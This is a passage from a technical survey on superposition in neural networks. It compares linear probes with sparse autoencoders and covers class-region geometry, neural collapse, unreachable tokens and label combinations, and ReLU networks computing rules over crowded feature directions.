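To see whether probes fail this way in larger systems, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations using 50 to 10,000 invented features with random directions, usually with ten active at a time. The task was again to report whether feature 1 was above 0.5, which guessing would get right about half the time. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in training and only with features from the second half in the test, so every test combination containing it was new.

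A sparse decoder given the true directions was about 97% accurate at every size. With up to 500 features, a sparse decoder that had to learn the directions from the activations reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. At larger sizes, it failed to learn the directions and was less accurate than the probe.

Mixing the features together seems to account for much of the probe's errors. The training data could also have contributed, because features from the second half of the list appeared only when feature 1 was absent, and a classifier could learn to treat them as evidence against feature 1. But a logistic classifier trained on the sparse decoder's output for the same examples could have learned the same shortcut, and it still reached 97%.

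SAEs also infer a few active features, but with a fixed encoder instead of a new search for each input. Probing their outputs gave no consistent advantage over probing the raw activations. Replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its learned directions hardly improved recovery of the true features, so the main problem was that the directions were wrong. With 5,000 features, one type of SAE activated about 120 features per input when only ten were active, and fewer than 1% of the features it activated were correct.

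*SynthSAEBench* (2026) also uses invented features but doesn't change their combinations between training and testing. Its linear probes achieved an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The best SAE reached about 0.88. SAEs can therefore be worse detectors than linear probes even when the test data resembles the training data.

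### Tests on language models

The features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers have to compare detectors on concepts that people have labelled. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this with 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly on the model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods on raw activations, then tested whether adding probes on SAE features to the choices improved the test result. SAE probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance. They brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

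Eight of the tasks had test data that differed from the training data. For example, the researchers translated some texts into another language and, in one task, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better than the SAE probes, partly because the SAE probes sometimes relied on irrelevant features. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight SAE features, including one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by 0.024. The changes to the test data affected many properties of a text at once, so the results don't show whether tilted probes caused any of the errors.

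Other comparisons also favour plain probes. Shi and colleagues review a study by Wu and colleagues in which five supervised methods, including linear probes, detected concepts better than SAE features did. The study covered 500 concepts in two Gemma models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined detectors of whether a question is answerable, comparing groups of one to five SAE features with probes trained on ten different samples of activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs trained on general data often fail to find concepts that carry over to new domains.

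An effect known as absorption can make an SAE feature miss a concept even when the true directions are perpendicular and so do not overlap. Suppose feature 2 only occurs with feature 1, as "short" only occurs with "starts with S". An SAE could represent the pair with two active units, but the sparsity penalty is smaller if one unit outputs v_1 + v_2 and the unit for feature 1 stays inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, but the detector for feature 1 misses every such case. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma-2-2B, where a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short".

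SAE features did help in one test where the training data lacked some combinations. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from a model's activations. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so half of the possible pairings never occurred. On balanced data, the classifier for the small model Pythia-70M was 24.4% accurate on its worst group. A person then read descriptions of the 67 SAE features that most affected the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random features left it at 24.4%. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the features judged irrelevant raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%.

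This result shows that SAE features can help a person remove a known shortcut. It is weak evidence about superposition, because a classifier trained on this data could have used gender even if the two features had perpendicular directions. A direct test of tilted probes would need natural texts with known features and deliberately withheld combinations of them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public benchmark of this kind. They compared methods on Gemma-2-2B using eight text-classification datasets without a shift, and the methods scored similarly: 95.8% for sparse decoding with learned directions, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAEs.

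### Confused attributes in a vision-language model

Models that connect images and text sometimes assign an attribute to the wrong object. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) suspected that superposition was the cause and tested the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. Given a picture of a red square and a green circle and the prompt "a green square", CLIP's heat map highlighted both objects. The researchers then made 500 pictures of simple shapes and looked for neurons that responded to particular shapes, colours and positions. Pairs of attributes that scored higher on their measure of superposition tended to have representations that were closer together and easier to confuse, though they describe the correlation as weak.

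The result is only suggestive, partly because the measure counts responses of individual neurons instead of overlaps between feature directions. It also adds together a neuron's responses to the two attributes, so a pair can score highly even if no neuron responds to both. And superposition isn't needed to explain this kind of mistake. If a representation adds up directions for red, green, square and circle, a red square with a green circle gives the same sum as a green square with a red circle, even if all four directions are perpendicular.

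### Can anyone recover the directions?

Sparse decoders require the feature directions, which cannot be determined from activations alone. For any invertible n by n matrix M, the directions WM with strengths M⁻¹a produce the same activations as the directions W with strengths a. Identifying a unique solution requires further assumptions, such as sparsity. Shi and colleagues review results showing that some standard SAE objectives recover the true features only when those features are extremely sparse.

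More is possible for someone who can choose the inputs. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, considers a function of the form

F(h) = g_1(u_1 · h) + … + g_n(u_n · h)

in which each term responds to h along one direction u_i. The directions and the response functions g_i are unknown, and n can be larger than m. An algorithm may ask for the value of F at any h, and the answers may contain a small error. Liu proves that it can recover every direction whose response is non-linear, up to sign and a small error, in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features, the dimension and the required accuracy. The directions can overlap heavily, provided that no two are nearly identical, and the responses must not change arbitrarily fast. The features don't have to be sparse.

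The responses must be non-linear because linear ones add up to a single linear function. If all five pentagon directions had the response g(t) = t, their sum would be zero for every h, and no query could detect them. Non-linear responses can be told apart in the Fourier transform of F, which breaks the function into waves. Each term appears there only along the line through its own u_i, and the algorithm searches for these lines.

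The theorem concerns directions, not the features active on a particular input, so someone who knew all five pentagon directions exactly would still have two explanations for 0.618 v_1. It also requires choosing h freely, whereas an SAE learns only from activations the network produces. There is strong evidence that no efficient general method exists for learning from random samples alone. Finally, the theorem requires F to be close to a sum of responses to single directions, but the later layers of a deep network generally combine features in more complicated ways.

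## Class regions when there are more classes than dimensions

A concept detector compares one reading with a threshold, while a classifier's output layer compares K scores with one another. Since the boundary between any two classes is flat, the region of a whole class also has a simple shape. An activation h belongs to class c if c's score beats every rival's:

(w_c − w_j) · h + (b_c − b_j) > 0 for every other class j

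Each of these K − 1 conditions holds in a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat surface, so the region of class c is an intersection of half-spaces. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) use this description in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* to search for classes that have no region.

An intersection of half-spaces is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Suppose two activations both belong to class c. At any point between them, the left-hand side of each condition is a weighted average of its values at the two ends. Both values are positive, so the average is too, and the point also belongs to class c. This holds for any K, m and angles between the class vectors, so no region under a linear output layer has a hole, a dent or a detached piece. Regions can have these shapes if the readout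 is non-linear, or when they are mapped back through the encoder to input space.

Crowding can still change how many faces a region has. In a plane, 100 evenly spaced class vectors of equal length produce 100 wedges with two faces each, because the conditions for the two neighbours imply those for the other 97 classes. In 512 dimensions, 1,024 class vectors can point along the axes, one in each positive and negative direction. Each region then has 1,022 faces, one for every rival except the class whose vector points the opposite way.

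The tilt of each face depends only on the difference w_c − w_j, so anything the two class vectors have in common cancels out. A feature that raises the scores for "beagle" and "terrier" equally has no effect on the choice between them. A step of length t along a feature direction v_i changes the gap between the two scores by t v_i · (w_c − w_j). With enough dimensions, an irrelevant feature could be perpendicular to this difference and leave the gap unchanged, but when directions are crowded, it will usually shift the gap a little.

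### Margins on a circle

The effect on margins is easiest to see in two dimensions. Place K class vectors of length one evenly around a circle and set all the constants to zero. Neighbouring vectors are 2π/K radians apart, and the boundary between them runs halfway, at an angle of π/K from each. The distance from the tip of a class vector to its nearest boundary is therefore

sin(π/K)

For three classes the margin is 0.87, as with the three spokes described earlier. It falls to 0.43 for seven classes and 0.031 for 100. When K is large, the margin is close to π/K, so doubling the number of classes roughly halves it. With margins this small, a slight disturbance can move h across a boundary.

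### Why high dimensions are kinder

In any number of dimensions, if two class vectors have length one and equal constants, the boundary between them passes halfway between their tips. Its distance from w_c is half the distance between the two vectors:

√((1 − w_c · w_j) / 2)

The smallest margin thus depends on the largest signed overlap. A negative overlap widens a margin, whereas the Welch bound treats overlaps of −0.5 and 0.5 as equally bad.

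With up to m + 1 classes in m dimensions, every pair of class vectors can have a negative dot product. The best arrangement is a regular simplex, which generalizes the equilateral triangle and regular tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. Each pair of vectors then has a dot product of −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With 100 classes in 99 dimensions, the margin is 0.711, slightly more than the 0.707 for perpendicular vectors.

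With m + 2 or more classes, at least one pair of class vectors must have an overlap of zero or more. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound by Rankin showing that the largest overlap can be exactly zero for up to 2m classes. Placing class vectors in both directions along perpendicular axes is one way to achieve this. ResNet-18 has 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions, which is within this range, so its class vectors could have the same smallest margin as 1,000 perpendicular ones.

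With more than 2m classes, some overlap must be positive, but it can stay small. By the earlier packing argument, 512 dimensions can hold 100,000 directions with no overlap above 0.3. As class vectors, these would have margins of at least 0.59, whereas 100,000 classes on a circle would have margins of 0.00003. By the same argument, a vocabulary the size of Llama 3 8B's could have margins of about 0.67 in 4,096 dimensions. These figures are for the best available arrangement of equal-length vectors, and a trained network may have smaller margins.

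### Neural collapse and softmax codes

Some networks approach the best arrangement. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse, which appears when training continues long after a network has learned to classify its training data. The activations from each class converge on a single point, the class mean. If the classes have equal numbers of examples and K is at most m + 1, the class means form a regular simplex. Each class vector also lines up with its class mean, measured from the average of all the class means.

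Ordinary training often stops before collapse. *The Sign Code* (2026) measured collapse in feed-forward networks of many widths and depths after 80 epochs of training on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. A ratio comparing the spread within classes to the spread between them should approach zero under collapse, but it stayed above 1 in most of the networks.

A simplex with more than m + 1 vectors does not fit in m dimensions. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) analyses what replaces it in networks where every h and every class vector has length one. Such networks are common in face recognition, where each person is a class. The analysis ignores the encoder's limits and assumes that training can place each example's activation anywhere on the sphere. It also assumes that the temperature, which divides all the scores before the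 softmax, is low. The training loss then depends almost entirely on the example whose correct class has the smallest lead over its closest rival, so the best solution makes the smallest lead as large as possible.

Jiang and colleagues call the resulting arrangement of class vectors a softmax code. It places K points on the unit sphere so that the smallest distance from any point to the convex hull of the others is as large as possible. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. The distance from a class's point to the hull of the others equals the largest lead that the class can have over all its rivals when h has length one.

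The hull distance differs from the margin. For the three spokes, the hull of any two vectors is the line between their tips. This line is 1.5 away from the third tip, while the margin is 0.87. On a circle with K ≥ 3 classes, the hull distance is 2 sin²(π/K), so it shrinks faster than the margin as K grows. For 100 classes, it is 0.002.

Three cases have a simple answer:

| Number of classes | Softmax code | Hull distance |
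|---|---|---|
| Any K above 2, in a plane | Evenly spaced on a circle | 2 sin²(π/K) |
| K up to m + 1 | Regular simplex | K/(K − 1) |
| K from m + 2 to 2m | For example, vectors in both directions along perpendicular axes | 1 |

Jiang and colleagues conjectured that softmax codes always coincide with spherical codes, which maximise the smallest distance between any two points. If so, low-temperature training also favours the widest possible margins, since a margin is half the distance between two points. They proved the conjecture for the first two rows of the table, and Alcala and colleagues have now proved it for the third.

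One half of the new proof shows that if no two class vectors have a positive overlap, then for each class vector w_c, all the others lie on or beyond the plane through the origin perpendicular to w_c. Their hull lies there too, so it is at least 1 away from w_c. The other half shows that any positive overlap brings some vector closer than 1 to the hull of the rest. The question remains open in general for more than 2m classes, the range that includes language models.

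The temperature can also determine which of several arrangements that are equally good by this measure has the lowest training loss. Six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron with an antipodal pair at right angles to it, or two triangles in perpendicular planes, and both arrangements have a smallest margin of 0.707. Alcala and colleagues proved that, among softmax codes, the tetrahedron and pair have the lowest loss at sufficiently low temperatures, and the two triangles have the lowest loss at sufficiently high ones. Both arrangements combine small shapes that Elhage and colleagues also saw in their toy models, where the shapes stored features instead of separating classes.

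### How many dimensions are enough?

For general K and m, Jiang and colleagues proved that a softmax code has a hull distance of at least

½ [(√π / K) · Γ((m + 1)/2) / Γ(m/2 + 1)]^(2/(m − 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and K is not too small. The useful part is the exponent. K enters the bound only as K^(−2/(m − 1)), so in 512 dimensions, going from a thousand classes to a million lowers the guaranteed distance by less than 3%, to about 0.47. In 10 dimensions the same increase would lower it by 78%. Put the other way round, the number of dimensions needed for a hull distance of ρ is roughly of the order of log(K²/ρ). It grows with the logarithm of the number of classes.

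To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, after narrowing the network's last hidden layer to 10 dimensions. The bound guarantees a hull distance of at least 0.17 in 10 dimensions, compared with 0.002 for the same classes in a plane. At low temperatures, the activations of each class gathered around their mean, and the class vectors lined up with these means. The smallest hull distance approached the best value the researchers could find by numerical search. Low temperatures also gave the best test accuracy. The researchers saw the same trends with two other network designs and on a face dataset with 10,000 people and 512 dimensions.

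They then trained versions of ResNet-50 with different numbers of dimensions on ImageNet. Accuracy fell slowly as the number of dimensions shrank, and its curve closely followed that of the best possible hull distance. The theory predicts this, but a narrower layer can also hold less information about the image, so the match doesn't prove that reduced separation caused the drop in accuracy.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced the restriction to vectors of length one with ordinary weight decay, using 30 classes in a plane, the class vectors had different lengths and uneven spacing. Softmax codes are therefore a reasonable model of face-recognition networks but only a rough model of a standard ResNet-18 or a language model.

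### Which classes become neighbours

Every class in a simplex is equally far from every other, but when there are too many classes to form a simplex, some pairs are closer than others, so it matters which class gets which vector. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a two-dimensional last layer on four classes: cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The best arrangement is a square, and in all five training runs cats and dogs received neighbouring vectors.

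The researchers also fixed the class vectors in advance and trained only the encoder. Accuracy was 89.95% when cats and dogs were at opposite corners, and 91.90% and 92.13% in the two arrangements that made them neighbours. With six classes, accuracy was 86.37% when the three similar pairs were separated, and 91.60% and 91.95% in two other arrangements. So a wide angle between similar classes can reduce accuracy, plausibly because similar images share many features, which makes it harder for an encoder to map them to opposite directions.

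### Crowding without a shortage of dimensions

Networks may also crowd their classes together when there are at least as many dimensions as classes. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied this case in a simplified model where the activations are again free to move but pass through L linear layers instead of one, and the loss does not penalise large weights. With one layer, training favours the simplex. With two layers and at least six classes, or three or more layers and at least four classes, the simplex is no longer the best solution, although training can still converge to it.

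More layers favor arrangements with fewer dimensions because the layers multiply together. If a matrix has a fixed overall size, spreading that size over r dimensions leaves each one with a factor of 1/√r. Each layer shrinks the scores again, so with L layers their final size is proportional to r^(−L/2). A simplex of K classes uses K − 1 dimensions, so for 10 classes and three layers, an arrangement in a plane produces scores about 9.5 times as large as the simplex does. Larger scores lower the training loss by making the predictions more confident, even though the angles between classes are worse. As L grows without limit, and under some symmetry conditions, the best solution places all the classes evenly on a circle, which has the smallest margins for its size of any arrangement discussed so far.

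Wide networks with random starting weights tend to begin close to the simplex, which may explain why the circle is uncommon in practice. Garrod and colleagues tested both effects by adding heads with different numbers of layers to a ResNet-20 and training it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small-image datasets with 10 classes each. Deeper heads used fewer dimensions to separate the classes, while wider ones generally used more. Across 45 MNIST networks, those that used fewer dimensions generally performed worse on new images. The number of classes per dimension can understate the crowding, because a network may not use all its dimensions.

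### Classes that can never win

If class vectors differ in length, a class may have no region. Suppose all the constants are zero and w_c lies inside the convex hull of the other class vectors. Then w_c is a weighted average of those vectors, so for any h the score w_c · h is the same weighted average of the other classes' scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so class c can at best tie for the highest score.

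If a fourth class is added to the three spokes, it may not get a region. The tips of the spokes form a triangle that contains every point within 0.5 of the centre, so a fourth class vector shorter than 0.5 can never have the highest score, whichever way it points. This cannot happen if all the vectors are different and have equal lengths. If they have length one, for example, setting h equal to w_c gives class c a score of 1 and every other class a lower score.

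Adding a constant to its score can let a class with a short vector win some inputs. If the fourth vector is zero and its constant is 0.1, the fourth class wins in a small triangle around the centre, where the other three scores are close to zero. In general, a class with a constant is unreachable exactly when some weighted average of the other classes' vectors equals its own vector and the same weighted average of their constants is at least its own constant.

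Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale classification in deep neural network with Label Mapping*, noted that a softmax cannot separate a class whose centre lies within the hull of the others, and that random centres become more likely to lie there as classes are added in a fixed number of dimensions. They concluded that the last hidden layer would have to grow with the number of classes, and proposed splitting the task among several smaller classifiers. But training doesn't place centres at random, and in high dimensions far more points lie outside the hull of the others than a drawing in a plane suggests.

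Grivas and colleagues checked 143 public translation models and seven public language models, such as BERT and GPT-2. Their method looks for an activation h at which a given token scores highest. It starts with h equal to the token's class vector. If another token scores highest there, it reflects h across the boundary between the two and tries again, up to 2,500 times. For the few tokens that remain, a slower exact method searches for the largest ball that fits inside the token's region, with every activation value limited to between −100 and 100. If no ball fits, the token is unreachable.

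The 13 models that had such tokens were all translation models from one family with 512 dimensions. None of the language models had any. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or strings of garbled symbols. Only two were recognisable word stems, and both were rare because the tokenizer usually split those words differently. Grivas and colleagues expect little effect on translations. They examined only choosing the highest-scoring token, whereas translation systems often compare several candidate sentences. The models are also small by current standards, but the method works for any output layer whose weights are public.

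### Having a region is not the same as learning to use it

When classes lie on a circle, each has a region, so a language model needs only two dimensions to be able to make any token the most likely. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove the stronger result that, with two dimensions and any vocabulary size, a model can also give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision. They argue that the more serious problem with a narrow output layer arises in training.

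During training, each score gets a correction based on its error, so a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 128,000 corrections, which together are called the gradient. The output layer reduces these to m numbers before they reach the rest of the network. In five families of language models, 95–99% of the gradient's length lay in directions that the output layer removes.

Much of that loss follows from the dimensions alone. If a gradient pointed in a random direction in a model with the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the lost part would have about 98% of the gradient's original length and the surviving part about 18%. These percentages don't add up to 100 because the two parts are perpendicular. However, Godey and Artzi found that relatively few directions carry 50–70% of the signal, so an output layer aligned with them could preserve much more.

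In one experiment, eight language models had the same 4,096-dimensional main network but output layers restricted to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest output layer needed 700 million tokens of training to match what the narrowest achieved with 11 billion. In another experiment, a model with 576 dimensions had to learn an artificial language in which each text repeats a single symbol. It learned this easily with a small vocabulary, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate tested, although each symbol appeared about 300 times in training. Weights that give every symbol a region exist, so the failure came from training.

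### Rankings and label combinations

Crowding rules out far more outcomes when a system needs the full order of the scores. Four classes can be ordered in 24 ways. In a plane with zero constants, each of the six pairs ties along a line through the centre. These lines cut the plane into 12 wedges, and the order is fixed within each wedge, so only 12 of the 24 orders can occur. Allowing constants raises the number to 18, and adding a third dimension makes all 24 possible. With 10 classes in a plane and no constants, only 90 of 3,628,800 orders are possible. If the vectors are in general position (no special alignments), changing the weights can change which orders occur but not how many.

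A similar limit applies when an input can have several labels at once, as a photograph can show both a dog and a car. The usual output layer then makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, and label i is on if w_i · h is positive. Suppose there are q labels in general position and no constants. The number of combinations that can occur is

2 [C(q − 1, 0) + C(q − 1, 1) + … + C(q − 1, m − 1)]

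where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For five labels in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 of the 32 combinations, since five lines through a point make 10 wedges. Constants raise the number to 16.

If the pentagon's five directions are the label vectors, every h switches on either two or three adjacent labels, except at points exactly on a boundary, so no other combinations are possible. No activation can switch on label 1 alone, since even h = v_1 gives readings of 0.309 for the two neighbouring labels. Making all the vectors the same length doesn't change this, because length has no effect on the sign of a reading. Adding a negative constant to each reading makes single labels possible, just as a negative bias helped in the toy models. With a constant of −0.5, h = v_1 switches on only label 1.

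The unreachable combinations can include ones that people need. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2024) examined three datasets, including MIMIC-III, in which a model assigns clinical notes any of 8,921 medical codes. With 50 dimensions and no constants, a trained output layer could not produce a set of seven codes that belonged to a note in the test data. All three datasets had unreachable test combinations when the layer was narrow enough. None had any with more than 200 dimensions, but future notes could still have unreachable combinations.

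### Guaranteeing every sparse combination

A layer with fewer dimensions than labels can't produce all 2^q combinations of q labels, but real examples usually have few labels. No note in MIMIC-III, for example, has more than 80. Grivas and colleagues therefore designed an output layer that guarantees every combination of up to k active labels, using 2k + 1 fixed columns of weights regardless of the total number of labels.

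The design assigns each label an angle t_i, evenly spaced around a circle. Apart from scaling, the label's weights are

(1, cos t_i, sin t_i, cos 2t_i, sin 2t_i, …, cos kt_i, sin kt_i)

The score of label i is then the height at angle t_i of a wave whose 2k + 1 coefficients are the activations in h. Such a wave can cross zero at any 2k angles. To switch on k separate labels, the encoder must produce a wave that crosses zero just before and just after each one, so that it is positive at those labels and negative at all the others. For 80 active labels this takes 161 columns, regardless of the total number of labels.

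*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* also reports that as labels are added, neighbouring angles get closer and some regions become too small for the checking software to detect. The encoder would need extreme precision to produce activations inside them. Adding ordinary trainable columns enlarges the regions. It also keeps the guarantee, because setting the activations for those columns to zero restores the original layer. In the experiments, the combined layer could produce all but a handful of the test combinations with only 25 trainable columns. On a dataset of medical abstracts, it outperformed a standard layer while using about half as many trainable weights.

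*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) applies the same idea to databases of facts, where a model must separate true from false answers to a query. For any fixed order of the candidate answers, we can count how many times each query's list switches between true and false. A model with one more dimension than the largest count can give every answer a score with the correct sign. The paper leaves open whether training can find such a solution.

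Requiring a margin makes the number of items matter again. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, study search systems that represent documents and queries as vectors of length one. Each document vector acts like a class vector and the query acts like h, and the system returns the k documents with the highest scores. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of N, some query must rank that set above all the rest by a score gap of at least 2γ. Then

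m ≥ log C(N, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

In the proof, two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, because a smaller change could not reverse the required gaps. Balls of radius γ around such queries therefore do not overlap, and at most (1 + 1/γ)^m of them fit in the available space.

For a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs and 425 for sets of 100. The bound grows only logarithmically with N, but the number of dimensions needed in practice can be much higher. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, with no text or encoder to constrain them, they needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 documents, compared with a lower bound of 4. A curve fitted to their small-scale results suggests that 512 dimensions would suffice for all pairs of about 500,000 documents, though this extrapolates far beyond the sizes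 they tested.

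## Why combining packed features can require bent boundaries

Crowding can also interfere with a single yes-or-no rule that combines features. An example is "feature 1 or feature 3", where either a floppy ear or a wagging tail should count as evidence for a dog. If there are five features, each either 0 or 1, on five perpendicular directions of length one, the readout (v_1 + v_3) · h equals a_1 + a_3, whatever the other three features are. A threshold of 0.5 then always gives the right answer, and the boundary is flat.

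### An "or" that no line can draw

In the pentagon, v_2 lies between v_1 and v_3. The tips of v_1, v_2, v_3 and v_4 form a four-sided shape whose diagonals, from v_1 to v_3 and from v_2 to v_4, cross. If a line had v_1 and v_3 on one side and v_2 and v_4 on the other, each diagonal would lie entirely on the same side as its endpoints. The crossing point would then be on both sides, which is impossible, so no line separates features 1 and 3 from the rest.

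Two ReLU neurons can do it:

ReLU(v_1 · h − 0.5) + ReLU(v_3 · h − 0.5) > 0.1

If feature 1 or feature 3 is active alone at strength 1, one neuron outputs 0.5 and the other outputs zero. Features 2, 4 and 5 produce readings of at most 0.309, so both neurons output zero. The rule therefore sorts all five single features correctly.

Its boundary has three straight parts. Where only one neuron is on, the boundary is the line v_1 · h = 0.6 or v_3 · h = 0.6. Where both are on, the condition becomes (v_1 + v_3) · h > 1.1. Since v_1 + v_3 = 0.618 v_2, this part is perpendicular to v_2 and lies 1.78 from the origin. It is about 0.1 long, and the boundary turns by 72 degrees at each end of it.

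The rule still makes mistakes at other strengths. Feature 2 alone falls on the wrong side of the boundary above a strength of about 1.78, and features 4 and 5 each do so above 1.94. The rule fails more seriously when features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1. Both neurons then output zero, and the rule outputs "no" although both features are present. Bending the boundary can't fix this, because feature 2 alone at strength 0.618 produces the same activation.

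Some rules need a bent boundary even without superposition, so a bend in a boundary is not evidence that features overlap. One example is "feature 1 or feature 2, but not both". When the two feature directions are perpendicular, the four possible activations form a square with "yes" at two opposite corners and "no" at the other two. The diagonals of a square cross, so no straight line can separate the "yes" corners from the "no" corners.

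### How often a flat boundary is enough

A line can separate any run of neighbouring corners of the pentagon from the rest. There are 20 such runs of one to four corners. A line can also leave all five corners on the same side, which picks out either all of them or none, so lines can pick out 22 of the 32 possible subsets. The ten they cannot pick out are the five pairs of features whose corners are not neighbours and the five sets of three that remain when such a pair is removed.

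Thomas Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the count in any number of dimensions. For N points in general position (in a plane, no three on a line), the number of ways a flat boundary can divide them in m dimensions is

2 [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, m)]

This is the earlier formula for label combinations with one more term, because the boundary's constant acts as an extra adjustable weight. For the pentagon, it gives 2 × (1 + 4 + 6) = 22. In 512 dimensions, flat boundaries can produce every labelling of up to 513 points, about 79% of the labellings for 1,000 points, and exactly half of those for 1,026 points. For 2,000 points, they can produce fewer than one in 10^100.

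If the points are the tips of feature directions, each labelling is an "or" over some subset of the features. But a typical subset of 2,000 features has about 1,000 members, and few useful rules are that long. Short rules do much better. Suppose all directions have length one and no two overlap by more than μ in either direction. To test for any of r chosen features, add up their directions and use the sum as the readout. When one of the chosen features is active alone at strength 1, the reading is at least 1 − (r − 1)μ. When any other feature is active alone, it is at most rμ. A threshold fits between the two if

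(2r − 1)μ < 1

If up to s features can be active together, each at strength 1, the same argument requires (2rs − 1)μ < 1.

By the earlier packing argument, 4,096 dimensions can hold about 28,000 directions with no overlap above 0.1. If only one feature is active at a time, a flat boundary is then enough for any "or" over five of those features. Overlaps between random directions mostly cancel, so a flat boundary also works for nearly all features in somewhat longer rules. Packing therefore requires a bent boundary mainly when the rule is long, the overlaps are large or many features are active together.

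### Cutting space into linear pieces

Each ReLU neuron divides its input space with a flat surface and outputs zero on one side of it. In the "or" example, the lines v_1 · h = 0.5 and v_3 · h = 0.5 cut the plane into four pieces. Within a piece, each neuron is either always on or always off, so the network's output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and any boundary there is flat. The "or" boundary runs through three of the pieces and bends only where it passes from one to the next.

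Later layers add more cuts, which bend where they meet the cuts of earlier layers. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing one on-off pattern form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces. A deep ReLU network therefore acts as one linear classifier within each polytope.

Researchers have long used the number of pieces to measure how complicated a function a network can express. The maximum grows exponentially with depth, but typical networks have far fewer pieces. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) finds that the number usually stays small throughout training, even on tasks where more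 pieces would help.

The count limits how many flat faces a boundary can have, since the boundary between two classes has at most one face in each piece. It doesn't measure how sharply the faces meet, or whether the boundary bends at all. A neuron that raises the scores of two classes equally adds a cut without bending the boundary between them. The count also depends on how pieces are defined, as *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) points out. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two on-off patterns but equals x everywhere, so it has two pieces if each pattern counts as a piece, and one if a piece is a region where the function is linear.

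Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed explaining a network using groups of neighbouring pieces as the basic units instead of feature directions, partly because a direction's meaning can change with scale. Scaling an activation preserves its direction but can switch later neurons on or off. For example, when they scaled up a hidden activation from a picture of a cougar, the network's answer changed to "cheetah". They also expected networks to place cuts between overlapping features, because ReLUs have to suppress the interference.

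They labelled each piece with its on-off pattern and tested the idea on the image classifier InceptionV1 and on GPT-2 models. Clustering activations by pattern alone grouped inputs with similar meanings. But directions they found with a standard factorisation method also had mostly consistent meanings, which supports the older view too. In the image classifier, the cuts were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

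Another prediction was only partly right. Black and colleagues expected that, as they scaled an activation up or down, the predicted class would change where cuts were dense. The cuts were densest about halfway back to the origin, yet many class changes happened far from the origin, where cuts were sparse. They were unsure whether the approach was worth the effort, since the number of pieces is enormous. The experiments also didn't measure overlaps between features, so they don't establish whether superposition causes the extra cuts.

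### Computing with fewer neurons than functions

Even if an "or" in the pentagon takes two neurons of its own, a network with millions of such rules may need far fewer than two neurons per rule if the rules can share them. A layer computes in superposition when it evaluates more non-linear functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a small example to output the absolute value of each feature. Computing each absolute value separately would take two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse, the network learned to share neurons among them. Where one neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output, another lowered it, and a final ReLU removed the negative remainder.

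In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied the larger task of computing "feature i and feature j" for every pair of on-off features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(a_i + a_j − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a constant of −1, so that it turns on when at least two features in its subset are active. The output for a pair is the average of all the neurons connected to both features. If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is active, a neuron turns on only if its subset contains another active feature, which is rare when features are sparse.

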